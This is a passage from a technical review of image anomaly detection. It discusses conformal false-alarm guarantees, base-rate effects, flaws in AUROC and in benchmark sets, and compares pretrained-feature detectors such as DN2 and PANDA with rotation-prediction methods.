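Even without such a change, the 1% is an average over all normal inputs. Suppose a tenth of a car detector's pictures are taken at night, and 8% of those cause false alarms, compared with 0.2% of the daytime ones. The overall rate is 0.98%, which meets the target, but the detector would be unusable at night. A separate calibration set for night pictures would fix this.

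The 1% is also an average over calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an "unlucky" set can make the results systematically wrong. The variation can be calculated if no scores are tied. With 999 calibration pictures and a target of 1%, nine out of ten calibration sets give a true false alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 99 pictures, one set in twenty gives a rate above 3%.

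Bates and colleagues therefore propose adjusted p-values that are valid for a stated share of calibration sets, such as 95%, instead of only on average. The adjustment makes the test catch fewer anomalies. The stronger guarantee still seems worth having for a detector that will make many decisions from one calibration set.

Sharing a calibration set also causes problems when testing whether a batch contains any anomalies. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent, because unusually low calibration scores make every new picture look more anomalous. In large samples, if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

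### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. Whoever checks them will look at more than ten normal inputs for each anomaly and may well stop taking the alarms seriously. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

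AUROC does not reflect this because it compares one anomaly with one normal input at a time, regardless of how rare anomalies are. If the scores for anomalies and normal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 99.75%. On one-class CIFAR-10, where 90% of test images are anomalies, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that 99.9% of alarms are real.

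AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that ranks 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below all of them has an AUROC of 90%. So does a detector that ranks 10% of normal inputs above every anomaly and the other 90% below all of them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first detector catches 90% of the anomalies and the second catches none.

Anyone reporting a detector for practical use should therefore give its detection rate at a low false alarm rate, and the share of its alarms expected to be real at a plausible frequency of anomalies. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common anomalies are in the test set, which seldom matches how common they are in use.

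A tester can also control the share of false alarms among all alarms, called the false discovery rate (FDR). (Kaur and colleagues use FDR to mean "false detection rate", the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm.) The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest. It finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i/m, where q is the chosen limit, and flags the first i inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q on average, even though the conformal p-values depend on one another.

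When anomalies are rare, this requires many calibration examples. Flagging 10 of 10,000 inputs with q = 10% is possible only if all ten p-values are 0.0001 or less, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples.

### Test sets that were too easy

For years, papers tested CIFAR-10 detectors on shrunken images from ImageNet and LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left visible noise in both sets, so a detector could spot these images by the noise without using their content.

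To demonstrate this, they devised a score that involves no learning. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, then measures how far the total is from the average total for the training pictures. They also built corrected versions of both sets.

| Detector, trained on CIFAR-10 | Old LSUN, AUROC (%) | Corrected LSUN (%) | Old ImageNet (%) | Corrected ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
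| Pixel differences | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

On the old LSUN set, the pixel differences beat every detector except CSI. On the corrected set, they did slightly worse than chance, and GOAD's score fell by 10.5 points. Rotation and shift prediction beat an ordinary classifier trained on labels on both old sets, but did worse than it on both corrected ones.

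The corrected sets use different pictures as well as better resizing, so the noise may not account for the whole drop. The ImageNet set now leaves out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as ambulances. But the pixel score collapsed, which leaves little doubt that noise was the main problem. Results on the old sets, which are common in papers from before 2021, are weak evidence of how well a method detects unfamiliar objects.

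Other results warrant the same suspicion. With CIFAR-10 as normal, iDECODe scored 99.98% on scenes from Places365 but only 86.0% on LSUN, which also shows scenes. The gap may come from how the images were prepared. Running a score as crude as the pixel differences on a new test set takes a few minutes, and a high result suggests that image preparation may be inflating the detector's score.

Outlier exposure has a related problem when the auxiliary outliers resemble the test anomalies. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with auxiliary outliers from ImageNet, as the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark does. The classifier reached 99.9% AUROC on test anomalies from Tiny ImageNet. The two sets have no classes in common, but both come from ImageNet and share its general look. Using outliers from Places365 instead lowered the result to 95.2%. The classifier trained with ImageNet outliers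 reached only 77.4% on CIFAR-10 pictures, which don't come from ImageNet.

### When class-based benchmarks give unstable rankings

*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, June 2026) questions the practice of using some classes of a dataset as normal and others as anomalies. The study tested detectors on a ten-class dataset, treating each class in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. The detectors often ranked the held-out class as more normal than the normal data.

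This can happen when the held-out class looks average. If pictures of deer resemble many other pictures in the dataset, they lie in a crowded region, and a detector that looks for isolated points will accept them as normal. Unusual pictures from the nine normal classes will score as more anomalous than the deer. Reversing the score would fix the result for deer but make it worse for other classes, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear.

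Ascárate and colleagues measure the risk with an index they call neighbourhood class leakage. For each picture, they find the k nearest neighbours in the chosen features and compute the share that belong to a different class. The index is the average of these shares over all pictures. With ten equally common classes, features that carried no information about class would give an index of about 90%.

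The next table compares the index with the share of held-out classes whose AUROC fell below 50%, averaged over k-NN, isolation forest and local outlier factor.

| Dataset | Features | Leakage (%) | Classes with AUROC below 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 24 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder | 23 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 76 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 79 | 50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 78 | 43 |
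| Imagenette | Autoencoder | 84 | 50 |

Inverted rankings were much more common at high leakage, but the six points fall into two groups, so they can't show at what leakage the risk starts to rise. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage, yet one has inverted rankings far more often, so the index is better treated as a rough warning.

The setting is also the reverse of one-class training. A single class is usually less varied, so an anomaly is less likely to look normal. Ascárate and colleagues tested no transformation detectors either. In the one-class CIFAR-10 results covered earlier, GEOM, GOAD and CSI all averaged 70% or more for every normal class, but the one-class SVM on raw pixels scored 40.9% with cars as normal. Weak features can therefore invert a ranking in one-class detection too.

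Ascárate and colleagues argue that a stronger detector would not solve the problem, because a high AUROC on a chosen class doesn't show that the score has a consistent meaning. Their argument is convincing for a fixed set of features, but leakage depends on the features, and features that group images by content would reduce it. Researchers who test on several normal classes should compute the index on their own detector's features and report the result for each held-out class as well as the mean.

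### Nearest neighbours on pretrained features

A network trained on a large collection of other pictures already has features that group objects by kind. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) showed how well such features detect anomalies without further training. Its baseline, DN2, runs each picture through a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet and keeps the features just before the final layer. The anomaly score is the average distance from these features to those of the nearest normal training pictures.

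PANDA goes one step further and adapts the features. The table compares both with the rotation and shift predictor of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Normal data | Training pictures per class | Rotation and shift prediction, AUROC (%) | DN2 (%) | PANDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.1 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | 2,500 | 80.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
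| CatsVsDogs | 10,000 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Aerial photographs | 649 | 73.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| MVTec | 242 | 65.5 | 86.5 | – |
| White blood cells | 59 | 57.7 | 87.4 | – |
| Bird species | 30 | 64.4 | 95.3 | – |
| Flower species | 10 | 65.9 | 94.1 | – |

The gap is widest on datasets with few normal pictures. Ten photographs of a flower are too few to train a network from scratch, but a pretrained network can still compare a new flower with them. The aerial photographs and blood cells have no upright direction, which puts rotation prediction at a further disadvantage.

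Better transformation methods narrow the gap with pretrained features on the larger datasets. CSI's 94.3% on CIFAR-10 beats DN2 but not PANDA, and its 89.6% on CIFAR-100 is below both. On MVTec, CutPaste trained from scratch reached 95.2%, well above DN2, which tends to miss small defects because it compares whole images.

### Adapting the features

PANDA pulls the normal features towards their centre c with the same loss as Deep SVDD, but it starts from the ImageNet network. The danger is also the same: the network can send every picture to c. PANDA discourages this by penalising changes to important weights:

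loss = average of ‖ψ(x) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here ψ(x) is the feature vector, θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, and θᵢ is its new value. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the ImageNet classification loss is to that weight. The network can change weights that ImageNet classification hardly uses, but changing the others adds a larger penalty to the training loss.

Stopping after a fixed amount of training did as well as the penalty on CIFAR-10. On cats and dogs it reached only 91.9%, worse than leaving the features unchanged, because the features collapsed for some classes. A user without anomalies to test on would not notice the collapse, so the penalty is the safer choice.

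(Reiss and colleagues also looked at Deep SVDD itself, which starts from an autoencoder. Replacing its training with whitening, a linear rescaling of the autoencoder's features, gave 64.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8% for the full method. That training seems to have contributed almost nothing.)

Contrastive learning is another way to adapt pretrained features, but *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the standard loss as a poor starting point. It pushes different normal pictures apart, and so spreads out features that were already close together. The proposed remedy is to measure angles from the centre of the normal features instead of from the origin:

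z = (φ(x) − c) / ‖φ(x) − c‖

φ(x) is the feature vector scaled to length 1. Two pictures of cars can now lie on opposite sides of c, which satisfies the contrastive loss, while both stay close to it.

This works less well when anomalies are subtle. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied the loss to videos of children's ears. Normal and abnormal images differed so little that their features stayed close together even after training.

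### Why pretraining makes rotation detectors worse

Since pretrained features are so useful, it seems natural to start a rotation detector from them. Reiss and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, and AUROC fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. They also measured how often the network named the correct rotation:

| Starting point | Normal pictures (%) | Anomalies (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 94.0 | 51.6 | 42.4 |
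| ImageNet weights | 92.3 | 61.3 | 31.0 |

Reiss and colleagues think the gap is smaller because a pretrained network relies more on orientation cues, such as the position of the sky, that normal pictures and anomalies share.

The first row is some of the best evidence for GEOM's assumption that a network will recognise transformations poorly on anomalies. The second shows a weakness of relying on that assumption. Most advances in computer vision produce features that work on more kinds of picture, and such features narrow the gap between normal images and anomalies that a rotation score depends on. A distance score such as DN2's doesn't have this problem.

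### Has pretraining already seen the anomalies?

ImageNet contains cars, ships, dogs and aeroplanes, so a network trained with its labels has already learned to tell most of the CIFAR-10 classes apart. A car detector built on that network uses features learned partly from labelled ships, and it is fair to object that this is no longer one-class detection. The objection is harder to check for networks such as CLIP, because CLIP's developers have not released the hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures used to train it.

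Reiss and colleagues accept that pretraining is a form of supervision, comparable to outlier exposure. But they point out that it happens only once and that the same features then work on very different images, citing results on clothes, aerial photographs, blood cells and factory parts.

Some of this evidence is weak. On Fashion-MNIST, the raw pretrained features gained only 1.3 points. On blood cells, a one-class SVM, which scored 75.4%, is a fairer baseline than rotation prediction. DN2 still beat the SVM by 12 points, and prior exposure to the anomalies can't explain that gain, because the blood cell images look nothing like ImageNet's photographs.

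How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. It rules out a direct comparison between PANDA and CSI as methods of learning from normal data alone. Scores on CIFAR-10 also probably overstate how well a pretrained detector would handle anomalies unlike anything in its pretraining data. But for a factory that wants to find cracked bottles, it doesn't matter if the network has seen cracked glass before.

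### Where the methods stand in 2026

Detectors that use pretrained features now lead on the standard image benchmarks. Transformaly scores 98.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, four points above CSI, and detectors built on DINOv2 have passed 99% on MVTec.

A pretrained network does not guarantee a good detector, however. PLUME, from Hermary and colleagues, uses a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and averaged 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on CIFAR-100. DN2 had reached 92.5% and 94.1% about five years earlier, also with an ImageNet ResNet. The two papers may have used different versions of the network, but PLUME's main comparison should still have included DN2.

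Among methods that learn only from normal images, those that predict transformations still do well. GEOM averaged 86.0% on one-class CIFAR-10 in 2018. The 2026 reconstruction method in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* averaged only 71.7%, even though its researchers used labelled anomalies to decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that it also trails transformation-based methods on several CIFAR-100 superclasses.

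OpenOOD v1.5 also still includes rotation prediction among the detectors it compares. These detectors are classifiers trained with class labels, so the results don't carry over directly to one-class detection. Abrahao re-ran many of them in 2026 with a ResNet-18. The next table gives AUROC for methods that don't use auxiliary outliers, tested on anomalies that resemble the normal data. The first score is the classifier's highest class probability, and the second is the distance to the nearest training features.

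| Training method | CIFAR-10, highest probability (%) | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours (%) | CIFAR-100, highest probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.0 | 90.6 | 80.3 |
| With rotation prediction | 92.5 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| GEODE | 90.3 | 89.0 | 81.9 |

On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction had the best result of any method in this group when the score was the highest class probability. It was slightly ahead of GEODE's best result with any score (92.3%), but the difference is within the variation between runs. Outlier exposure did better than both, at 94.9%.

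The advantage depends on both the score and the dataset. With a nearest-neighbour score, adding rotation prediction made the CIFAR-10 classifier slightly worse, and on CIFAR-100 it also did worse than the ordinary classifier. GEODE's lead on CIFAR-100 comes partly from training for 400 passes instead of 100. The ordinary classifier reached 81.7% with 400 passes, and nobody has reported how rotation prediction performs with the same training.

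### When to train from scratch

For photographs, a pretrained network with a nearest-neighbour score is the sensible starting point, and a detector trained from scratch should have to outperform it. The pretrained method takes an afternoon to set up, works with a handful of normal pictures and doesn't require choosing a transformation.

Predicting transformations is still worth trying when no general-purpose network exists for the data, as with recordings from an unusual sensor. Reiss and colleagues name the lack of such a network as the main limitation of their approach, although they found no image dataset where it applied. A device may also be too small to run a large network, or a licence may forbid its use. In these cases, transformations are a strong option if there are thousands of normal examples and the classifier can recognise the transformations on held-out ones. Researchers may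 also avoid pretraining because they want to measure how well a detector can work when it learns only from normal data.

A rotation classifier is also worth adding to a pretrained detector when a turned part counts as defective, as with MVTec's transistors. If each produces a conformal p-value, rejecting a part when either value is 0.005 or less keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 1%, however closely the two scores are related.
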